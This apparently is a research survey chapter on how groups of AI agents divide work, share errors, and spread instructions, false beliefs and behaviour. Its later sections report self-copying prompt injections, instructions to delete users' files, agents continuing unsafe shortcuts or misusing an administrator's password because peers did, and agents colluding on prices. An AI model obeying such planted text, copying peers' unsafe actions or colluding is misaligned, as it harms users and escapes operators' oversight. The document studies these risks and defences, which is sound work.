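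These two correlations are close to measured ones. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet shared acceptance of false claims was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher.

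They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, by asking models about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both statements share an error. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could establish that at least 11% were. It misses any error that both models make consistently, such as when both accept only the false statement.

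It is less certain that models' errors keep overlapping more as the models improve. A stronger model gets only the harder questions wrong, so its errors may coincide with another model's even if the two have not become more alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) also provides a counterexample. Among the 12 models it tested on commonsense questions with a hidden catch, the five most similar pairs were all weaker open models, and the five least similar pairs all included Claude Opus 4.7. This is one narrow test, but it shows that the trend on the 2025 leaderboards does not hold for every task.

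### When every copy makes the same choice

Copies also behave alike when there is no right answer. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, over half chose either a program that draws images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

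Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, scaffold and context, so when all three are nearly the same, the agents make nearly the same choices, even with a huge range of options. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. The examples are striking, but they don't measure how often this happens, and no group of people did the same tasks for comparison.

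Identical branch names are easy to fix, but identical habits do more damage when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Frequent requests help a lone agent get the next free place, but they flood the system when every agent makes them. A shared forum where agents agree on rules might prevent this, but Anthropic warns that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

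In both experiments, the agents did worse because they were too similar. A group can also fail when its members know different things. Suppose four agents have to decide which of two functions causes the double charge. All four have the same two log entries, which point to the payment function. Each also has a different entry of its own that points to the invoice function. Together, the entries favour the invoice function by four to two. But each agent sees two entries for the payment function and only one for the invoice function, so all four would vote for the wrong function. They can find the right answer only by sharing their entries. Choi and colleagues' model does not cover this case because its agents exchange answers, not facts.

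Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this kind, such as choosing whom to hire or which property to buy, with 400 episodes for each model. After a discussion, the agents voted between two options. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because they didn't share and use the information, rather than because they weighed it badly.

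Human groups make the same mistake. They discuss what everyone already knows, and someone with a decisive fact either never mentions it or stops pressing it once the others agree on a different answer. Agents could avoid this by giving more weight to a lone dissenter, but a mistaken or dishonest agent could then more easily mislead the group.

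## Orchestrators and swarms: dividing work among many agents

When a group divides work, each agent does a part that no other agent does, whereas in a vote or a debate every agent works on the same question. Dividing the work can let the group get more done, but the parts have to be correct and fit together.

### Who assigns the work and who can read it

Groups of agents differ mainly in who assigns the work and which agents can read one another's output. Besides the orchestrator and the swarm in the billing example, two other structures are common. Independent parallel agents get their assignments from a person or a program and don't read each other's output. For the billing fault, a script could start one agent per source file and collect their lists of suspected errors. In a group of peers, all the agents can message one another and none has authority over the rest, so they have to agree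 on who does what. A swarm is in effect a large group of peers.

Many products sold as swarms have an orchestrator. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes an organisation "with a boss, employees, and division of labor", in which a main agent directs up to 300 subagents through as many as 4,000 steps. The "ultra" setting in ChatGPT also has a primary agent that delegates tasks and combines the results, according to OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026). In both products, one agent collects the results in its context. A leaderless swarm has no such agent, so nobody can follow its work by reading a single agent's record.

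### Searches and chains

In some tasks, the group succeeds if any one agent does. In others, every part has to go right. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, give a formula for each case. If N agents search separately for the same thing and each finds it with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1, a single agent usually fails, but 20 agents succeed 88% of the time. Now suppose that one agent needs a piece of information from each of the others, and each transfer works with probability q. It receives everything with probability

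qᴺ⁻¹

With q = 0.98 and 21 agents, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The same calculation applies to a chain of 20 steps in which each agent builds on the previous agent's result. About a third of such chains end in a wrong result, even though each step is 98% reliable.

A check in the middle of the chain helps. Suppose a reviewer reads the work after step 10, catches 90% of faulty results, never rejects a good one, and can have the ten steps redone once. The probability that the first half is right rises from 0.82 to 0.95, and that of the whole chain from 0.67 to 0.78. Adding a similar check on the last ten steps raises the chain's probability to 0.91. A single check at the end, which would have to send back all 20 steps, raises it only to 0.87 and repeats almost twice as many steps on average as the two checks together. If the reviewer shares the agents' blind spots and misses 60% of their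 errors, the check after step 10 alone raises the chain's probability only to 0.72.

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) builds such checks into the scaffold. Each part of a job has its own acceptance conditions and a reviewer, usually the agent that assigned it. No agent can start work that depends on another part until that part has passed review. If the requirements change, earlier approvals lapse. AutoSwarm completed more programming, planning and financial analysis tasks than single agents and older multi-agent systems.

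### Training agents to work together

*Kimi K2.5* avoided the problem of dividing credit among a team by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator. On broad searches, the system finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Coordination* that freezing the subagents creates a mismatch, because the orchestrator learns to work with old versions of the model, while the finished product may use the new version in both roles.

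Their own method, LEAD-RL, trains one model as both main agent and subagent. The model makes several complete attempts at a research question, each with its own team. Training reinforces the main agent's actions in attempts whose final answer scores above the group's average and discourages them in attempts that score below it.

The subagents' credit also depends on their reports. A judge model reads each report along with the assignment, the correct answer to the question and the search results behind the report. It does not see the team's final answer. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and any judgement with less than 0.8 confidence counts as neutral. The label determines which lessons the subagent learns from the team's result:

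| Subagent's report | Team scored above average | Team scored below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Reinforced | No effect |
| Neutral | Reinforced | Discouraged |
| Harmful | No effect | Discouraged |

For example, a subagent may correctly rule out a tempting wrong answer, but the main agent may choose it anyway. Training with shared credit would then discourage the subagent's good work, whereas LEAD-RL would not.

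On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, this method was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than the same joint training with shared credit. It also needed 24.5% fewer steps, counting only the slowest subagent in each parallel stage, although training did not reward speed. However, the judge needs the correct answer, so the method suits questions with known answers.

Jha and colleagues removed the leader altogether. In their method, s³, all the agents are copies of one model and work at the same time. Each decides when to work alone, when to write to its teammates and when to read their messages. They all receive the same reward:

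R = S(1 − 0.25u)

S is 1 if any agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets a reward of 0.875. The method does not try to work out which agents deserve credit. It compares eight teams on the same problem and reinforces everything the more successful teams did, and the effect cancels out for habits that good and bad teams share.

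In one task, each agent held a private number and the team had to return the complete sorted list. Teams trained with four agents and tested with eight solved over 25 times as many of these problems as the strongest alternative. In the other task, agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit. Agents that communicated did nearly 50% less repeated work, and they beat equally large groups of separately trained solo agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. Agents cooperated less well when each was rewarded only for its own success.

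These were toy tasks, and the models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The experiment shows that peers can learn to organise themselves, which Kimi's frozen subagents could not do. It doesn't show how well the method works for large models, about which companies disclose less. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.6 "end-to-end" with multi-agent orchestration, but gave no details of the method.

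### Where groups help and where they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these structures. Its latest version covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of group: independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, peers who debated, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and some messages between peers. Every system had the same prompts, tools and total budget.

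| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | about 21% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | about 56% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% |

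Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting a Minecraft object is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. Groups of agents invented extra jobs, such as having one agent check an inventory that every agent could already see.

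The study also gave groups and single agents an equal budget, averaging only 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, which a group had to divide among its members and use partly for messages. It therefore tests only whether a group uses a small fixed budget better than one agent does. In practice, developers often add agents in order to use more tokens, and today's agents can use millions on one task.

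Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since little is left to gain, but the evidence is weaker than the precise number suggests. The term behind the rule was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for results on the same benchmark being related. With six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of the kind of task. On the office tasks, for instance, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a group of peer agents still did slightly better.

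#### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The study is widely quoted for finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and groups with an orchestrator only 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread because the study uses two measures of error amplification. One is the share of tasks a group fails divided by the share a single agent fails, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply that independent groups failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Groups with an orchestrator failed 53.7%, almost the same as a single agent.

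The figures 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which uses the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that a group gives 17 or 4 times as many wrong answers. This measure had no clear relationship with success once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups.

#### How the groups went wrong

In an earlier study of why multi-agent systems fail, Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure. They fall under three headings: badly specified work, agents at cross purposes, and poor checking. Kim and colleagues built on this scheme and measured four types of error:

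| Error | Single agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | Not given |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Leaving out needed context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | Not given |
| Failed coordination | Not applicable | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Independent agents made about as many errors as a single agent, because nobody checked their work before a program combined it. An orchestrator or a debate caught some of these errors. The hybrid had the most lines of communication and by far the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. But fewer errors of these kinds did not mean more completed tasks. Across all six benchmarks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and a group with an orchestrator 46.3%.

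### Finding flaws and building a game

Two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 tested newer models with much larger budgets. In the search for software flaws described earlier, the swarm of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview chose for itself where to look. It found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Independent agents running the same model found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

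However, the independent agents were told to search only each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Within the core directories, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw found. The swarm could both search anywhere and communicate, so we cannot tell from the full totals how much each advantage contributed. Communication may still have helped, since the swarm's agents built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

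The swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with only 12 in both sets. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but running the independent agents as well as the swarm would have added nine flaws.

A missed flaw does not spoil another agent's work. To test agents that depend on each other, Anthropic gave each swarm of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Every agent had its own machine and access to a forum and a shared code repository. To add code to the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that someone had to merge into the main version.

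Anthropic measured the share of these requests that agents merged and how much the agents shared code. If an agent works on a single file and writes 30% of it, its sharing score is 0.7, because others wrote the rest. An agent that works only on its own files scores zero.

The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often produced conflicting changes and abandoned them. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 requests to merge code, respectively, and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its requests while its agents also shared a good deal of code.

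Most of the newer models had learned to stay out of each other's way, though the merge rate alone would suggest that they had learned to cooperate. Staying out of the way is often sensible, and human programmers divide code into modules for the same reason. But the parts of a game must also fit together, and every swarm produced a bad game, with a baffling interface and a world that did not run at human speed. Giving the agents fixed roles or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference. Anthropic also blames the models' poor taste in games, so better coordination alone might not have made the games good.

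### The largest runs

Some of the clearest successes for large groups of agents have been on scientific problems. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, up to 48 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 carried out a theoretical search for materials that would keep an unusual state of electrons stable. A larger energy gap makes the state more stable, and a separate program calculated the gap for every proposal. The agents had no leader and posted their ideas and results on a shared board.

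On one starting model, the strongest swarm enlarged the gap by a factor of 10.8, while six isolated agents enlarged it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2. In an 18-agent swarm, agents built on each other's partial results. One agent found a change that enlarged the gap by a factor of 1.3, and a second reached 2.4 with a different kind of change. A third combined the discoveries of six agents to reach 2.9, then searched further and ended above 10. Agents in the swarm changed both kinds of quantity together in 45% of their tests, compared with under 1% for isolated agents. The large gains required changing both.

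Zhang and colleagues note that each swarm agent used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, but a swarm has many more agents, so the budgets were not equal. A fairer test would compare the swarm with the best of 18 isolated agents. Still, the best of six reached less than a third of the swarm's result. The swarm's agents were recorded reusing each other's findings, which explains the gap.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem was far larger. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once. Agents could communicate only within their own group, and different groups worked on different versions of the problem. The effort used about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message, so the agents worked for long stretches between messages. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents took about 50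 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

People steered this work in more ways than the single redirection described in ClawBeat's summary. OpenAI's staff chose which versions of the problem each group would attempt. After agents solved the frictionless problem, the staff moved in agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Partway through, they replaced the model with a further trained version. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents also built on years of human work, particularly a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

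The proof is correct, and a computer has checked it. The run shows that 10,000 agents can produce an important result together. But OpenAI did not report what one agent, or 100, could have done with the same model and hints, so it is unclear how many agents were needed.

### Is one well-run agent enough?

The case for a single agent is strongest in programming. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had OpenAI's models build whole programs from a description and scored the programs with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, letting the agent use subagents raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

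Subagents helped more on hard tasks, in large part because a single agent stopped checking its work too soon. One task was to rebuild a database tool called atlas, with a working copy of the original to compare against. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests, while using subagents raised the score to 77%. A short instruction to try out the original thoroughly before writing any code raised the single agent's score to 75%, at a fraction of the cost of subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone without the instruction, and subagents added only two percentage points.

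Subagents also benefit from starting with an empty context. In very long runs, a single agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement. Periodically restarting it with the code but not the old conversation led to faster early progress in every comparison. A simple change to how one agent works again provided part of the benefit of using a group.

This is good evidence against adding subagents by default, but the researchers knew what to change only because they had compared the two set-ups and studied the difference. A user with a new task may not know which instruction is missing. Subagents also wrote more modular code. On delta, a program that displays differences between files, the single agent put nearly everything in one file. When both set-ups worked on delta until a large budget ran out, the group finished clearly ahead, even at equal cost. On tasks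 where the single agent divided its code into modules itself, the gap was small or the single agent won.

For most programming jobs, then, one agent with good instructions and a way to test its work is the better first choice. This argument applies less well to searches like the one in physics, where a program could score every proposal and agents improved on each other's partial results. A company that needs an answer today may also be willing to pay several times as much for a group that finishes sooner, if the work can be done in parallel.

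## How instructions, false beliefs and behaviour spread between agents

The agents in the physics search did well because each discovery soon reached the others through a shared board. Errors and planted instructions travel by the same route. To stop them, an agent has to notice something different in each case:

| What passes on | In the billing example | What the reading agent would have to notice |
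|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction | A customer's complaint contains a line telling agents to skip the tests and copy the line into their reports | The line comes from someone with no authority over the agent |
| A false statement | An agent posts that the time-zone code causes the double charge | The statement is wrong, or all the posts repeating it go back to one source |
| A way of behaving | An agent's log shows it using the administrator's password, and others follow | The programmer never allowed this, however many agents do it |
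| A trait carried by unrelated text | An agent's posts about invoice numbers shift other agents' preferences on another subject | A change in its own answers, since the text shows nothing wrong |

A filter that looks for commands could catch the line in the complaint but would miss the rest. A fact-checker would pass the log because everything in it is true.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose k other agents read each affected agent, and a share q of them adopt the content and pass it on. Each affected agent then affects kq others on average, a figure that epidemiologists call the reproduction number. If kq is below 1, the spread dies out, and the average number of affected agents, including the first, is

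1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1/(1 − kq)

With six readers and q = 0.1, kq is 0.6 and the average total is 2.5 agents. With q = 0.2, kq is 1.2 and the content can keep growing, although the tenth generation averages only about six agents. If readers decide independently, the content still dies out by chance 63% of the time, so a network that has survived one or two bad messages may still be vulnerable.

*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how far an attack could spread by multiplying its success rate by the number of contacts each agent has. The attack succeeded 40% of the time against the most resistant model tested, so with five contacts per cycle, each affected agent would affect two more. Even if people cleaned up 5% of affected agents in every cycle, about 95% of agents would end up affected. The success rate comes from experiments, but the projection assumes a network in which every agent has the same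 number of contacts.

### Where real networks differ

Real agents have very unequal numbers of contacts. Suppose contacts run both ways, and 95% of agents have two contacts while 5% have 82, so the average is still six. A randomly chosen contact leads to one of the well-connected agents about two times in three. The agent reached has about 56 further contacts on average, so even with q = 0.1 it affects about 5.6 others rather than 0.6. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) cites findings that some networks with extremely well-connected hubs have no threshold.

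Copies of one model also don't decide independently. Suppose one message in ten persuades every copy and the other nine persuade none. One message in ten would then reach every agent, even though the average q of 0.1 and kq of 0.6 look safe.

An operator may not know k. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and confirmed that, in one of them, two environments meant to be separate could exchange data by default. Agents can also affect each other without a direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that never communicated directly but read documents their users exchanged. In its larger simulations, an attack that began in one document reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops.

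Other differences slow the spread. Readers overlap, agents lose interest, and some correct what they read. According to *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026), the classical model predicts that nearly everyone will encounter a false claim once the reproduction number exceeds 1, but real misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) therefore distinguishes agents that have only received a claim from those that repeat it and those that have rejected it. An agent that has rejected a claim can become susceptible again if it loses the evidence against it, for example when condensing its notes.

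Content can also reach many agents without passing from one to the next. Anderson calls this environment-to-agent spread in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. If a thousand agents work in the same code repository, a single bad file can affect them all, and kq does not describe the damage.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of prompt injections with instructions for each agent to pass them on. They tested these in chains of agents and in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. In the towns, the number of affected agents grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off when few unaffected agents remained. Labelling messages from other agents helped only when combined with other defences.

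*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models and a subtler route, in which agents persuade each other in ordinary conversation. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers gave one agent an idea to spread and allowed it only to send messages. They had another model rewrite the idea over many generations to find wording that spread well. They counted an agent as converted only if, at the end, its notes clearly promoted the idea.

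Love of whales and concern for the welfare of AI spread among agents running most of the models. The harmful idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. These ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest.

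The second experiment tested longer chains, with up to ten links. After two agents talked, the scaffold wiped their contexts, so an idea could survive only in their files. A converted agent then met a new one. Many ideas changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a remark that agents depend on a common type of hardware and the Linux operating system. Text that included instructions to copy it exactly lasted better.

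The researchers also spread instructions to act, which ranged from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Agents got the next agent to adopt the instruction 55% of the time if they had saved it in the file that defines their identity, which the scaffold loads at every start, and 17% of the time if they had saved it elsewhere. In the second case, they usually failed because they never mentioned the instruction. The overall rate was about 50%, so the spread would grow if each agent that adopted the instruction met more than two new agents.

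But the researchers had optimised these texts for the models they tested, and most of the agents had no other work. Agents with a task often forgot to pass the message on. A short paragraph in the agents' instructions warning of self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all spread, even when the researchers evolved new texts to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the affected agent to delete the text from its files. Susceptibility also varied by model in ways that general ability did not explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instructions even when they were in its own identity file, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to convert as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

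Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. That is a fair reading of their results, although Anderson suggests the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in a real swarm.

### False statements

A general warning is much less effective against a false statement, which need not ask the reader to do anything unusual. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent to promote a false claim to five honest agents. All 540 claims were about things the researchers had invented, such as fictional products. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small simulated web. The promoter published articles there, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

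When the researchers asked each model about the claims directly, it accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a group, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Averaged over three such arrangements, acceptance was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models were not always more resistant. In the Qwen family, acceptance was 85% for the model with 8 billion parameters and 94.5% for the one with 32 billion.

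The test is somewhat unfair, because the only information about the invented things on the agents' simulated web came from articles supporting the claim. A careful person might also believe in an unfamiliar product after reading several articles about it. In March 2026, newspapers reported that several AI assistants had recommended a fitness wristband that existed only in paid promotional articles. But one-sided evidence doesn't excuse all the errors, since the Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims that the researchers had designed to be impossible.

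Agent-to-agent spread was only part of the cause. Acceptance stayed high when honest agents published nothing, and changing who could message whom barely affected the final rates for most models. All the agents could search the same web, so the promoter's articles could reach everyone directly. In the two small models tested this way, removing the promoter halfway through barely helped, because the articles and the agents' notes were still there. Acceptance five rounds later was within 0.8 percentage points of its level at the removal.

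Yu and colleagues compared several remedies on one of these models:

| Remedy | Honest agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Adding articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending every agent a correction | 27.8% |

The reminder probably had so little effect because an agent cannot tell that a product is invented by thinking harder about it. A correction supplies the missing information, but someone must first discover that the claim is false.

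Falsehoods can also arise when no agent intends to deceive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, for example for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from the latest version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. The score doesn't separate missing facts from false ones, and a humorous rewrite is bound to drop details. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but newer models still change a message as they retell it, as the drifting ideas in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains show.

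### Copying what other agents do

An agent that would not take an unsafe shortcut on its own may still continue one that is already under way. Wu and colleagues tested four models in 20 scenarios where an agent could take real actions on a computer. On normal tasks, the models did something harmful in 0% to 5% of scenarios. The researchers then gave each model a record of unsafe work in progress, produced by a model they had altered to behave badly, and told it to continue. The rate of harm rose to between 40% and 95%. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked the same models for the same harmful result.

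The record therefore presented the harmful goal as established work, and perhaps as the agent's own. Models judge their own earlier actions leniently, so a message from another agent might carry less weight. The experiment also followed only one handover, so it does not show that unsafe behaviour would spread through a group. There is some evidence of such spread outside the laboratory. Anderson recounts that in the attack on Hugging Face, an agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it".

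If agents copy unsafe behaviour much more often than they start it, tests of single agents can be misleading. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of starting an unsafe shortcut. A test of 20 agents would almost certainly find nothing, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 starts it is 63%. How far the shortcut then spreads depends on how readily the other agents copy it.

### Traits in unrelated text

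In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether an effect like subliminal learning occurs between running agents, whose parameters don't change. They first searched for three-digit numbers that shifted a model's preferences. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They then gave such a number to the first agent in a chain of six and asked it to spread its love for the number down the chain. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

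With ten such numbers, the sixth agent named the lion on average 3.1 times as often as a model that had taken part in no conversation. But conversations about random numbers also raised the rate. Compared with those conversations, the increase was about twofold, and by the sixth agent the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

The effect on truthfulness was small. In a three-agent chain, the researchers compared numbers that had made the first agent more truthful with numbers that had made it less so. On questions about common misconceptions, the gap in scores between the best and worst numbers was 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. Talking about any of these numbers lowered scores by more than that. The third agent scored about 73% to 75%, compared with 78.7% for a model with ordinary instructions and no conversation about numbers.

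A hidden association can outlast several conversations, but this experiment gives little reason to fear that it would make a group of agents dangerous. A reader can notice that agents oddly keep praising the number 613, but cannot see how the number affects a particular model. The associations differ between types of model, so a mixed group should offer some protection.

### Moltbook

Spread between agents is hard to measure outside an experiment. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a striking post is evidence of spread only if an agent wrote it in response to something it had read. A person may have typed the post instead, or an agent may have written it on its owner's instructions.

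The timing of posts can help with part of this problem. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) used a record of the network's first twelve days, containing 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments with timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second. Lewis selected three agents whose machine signatures ruled out a person operating them directly. An owner could still have given any of them a personality or a mission beforehand.

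Similar posts are also poor evidence of copying. Two Moltbook agents could start similar religions without copying each other, for the same reason that Anthropic's game-building agents chose identical branch names.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) counted mentions of particular skills and tools in 1,818 Moltbook communities. Mentions of prompt injection appeared in 1.5% of posts and had a reproduction number of 1.09, so new communities started mentioning it slightly faster than others stopped. Because the study counted mentions, a post warning about prompt injection could count as much as one attempting it, and an agent that mentions a technique may not be able to use it.

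Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for ideas that cause agents to pass them on. They found several attempts to spread such ideas, but no sign that any had been very successful. Their experiments on a local imitation of the site suggest three reasons: agents trusted posts less than private messages, unrelated posts competed for attention, and reposts diluted the message until it stopped spreading. In one model, the message spread moderately well, but only when they combined it with conventional malware.

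### Why more suspicion is not enough

One remedy for agents that believe too much of what they read is to make them more suspicious. Anthropic tested how well its models detect a liar without being warned that there is one. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information about the world came from four scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, so its reports eventually contradicted those of the others.

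Newer models generally coped better with the lying scout. As it lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. The first was to trust every scout equally, and the second was to ignore a scout once two others had contradicted it. The second rule works here because three of the four scouts are honest and their reports overlap. It would fail if two scouts repeated the liar's false reports.

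It would also fail when the one agent that disagrees is right. Most groups in Anthropic's experiment on hiring and property decisions already gave too little weight to facts that only one agent knew. A group that distrusts any claim made by only one agent would do even worse.

Suppose agents receive 100 reports that contradict what everyone else says, of which 60 are true and 40 false. If they believe them all, they make 40 mistakes. If they reject them all, they make 60, and if they reject half at random, they make 50 on average. If they check each report and are right 90% of the time, they make only ten. General suspicion leads agents to believe fewer false reports but reject more true ones, whereas checking each report reduces both kinds of mistake. Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, so a model can become harder to fool without ignoring lone dissenters.

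*Multi-Agent Security Tax*, by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, describes a simulated team in which an attacker controls one member. Defences that limited the spread of the attacker's instructions could also make the other agents worse at working together. An agent that treats every message as a possible attack will hesitate over legitimate requests too.

People have ways of deciding whom to trust in a particular case. Anthropic cites reputation, which people risk losing if they lie, and courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions. In the scout experiment, the listener could identify the liar only from the contradictions, and the liar had no reputation to lose.

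## Collusion and conflict between agents

A seller with a reputation to protect is less likely to cheat its customers. But a reputation for keeping promises also helps sellers who agree with each other to keep prices high, at their customers' expense.

Agents collude when they coordinate without their operators' approval in a way that harms the operators or third parties. Agents coordinate when each adjusts its behaviour to what the others do or to what it predicts they will do.

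| Case | Do the agents coordinate? | Did the operators approve? | Who is harmed? | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents divide the billing program's files between them | Yes | Yes | Nobody | No |
| Two copies of a model set the same high price without seeing each other's | No | No | Buyers | No |
| Sellers agree on a minimum price in private messages | Yes | No | Buyers | Yes |
| Sellers keep prices high by watching each other's public listings | Yes | No | Buyers | Yes |
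| Owners tell their agents to fix prices | Yes | Yes | Buyers | By the owners |

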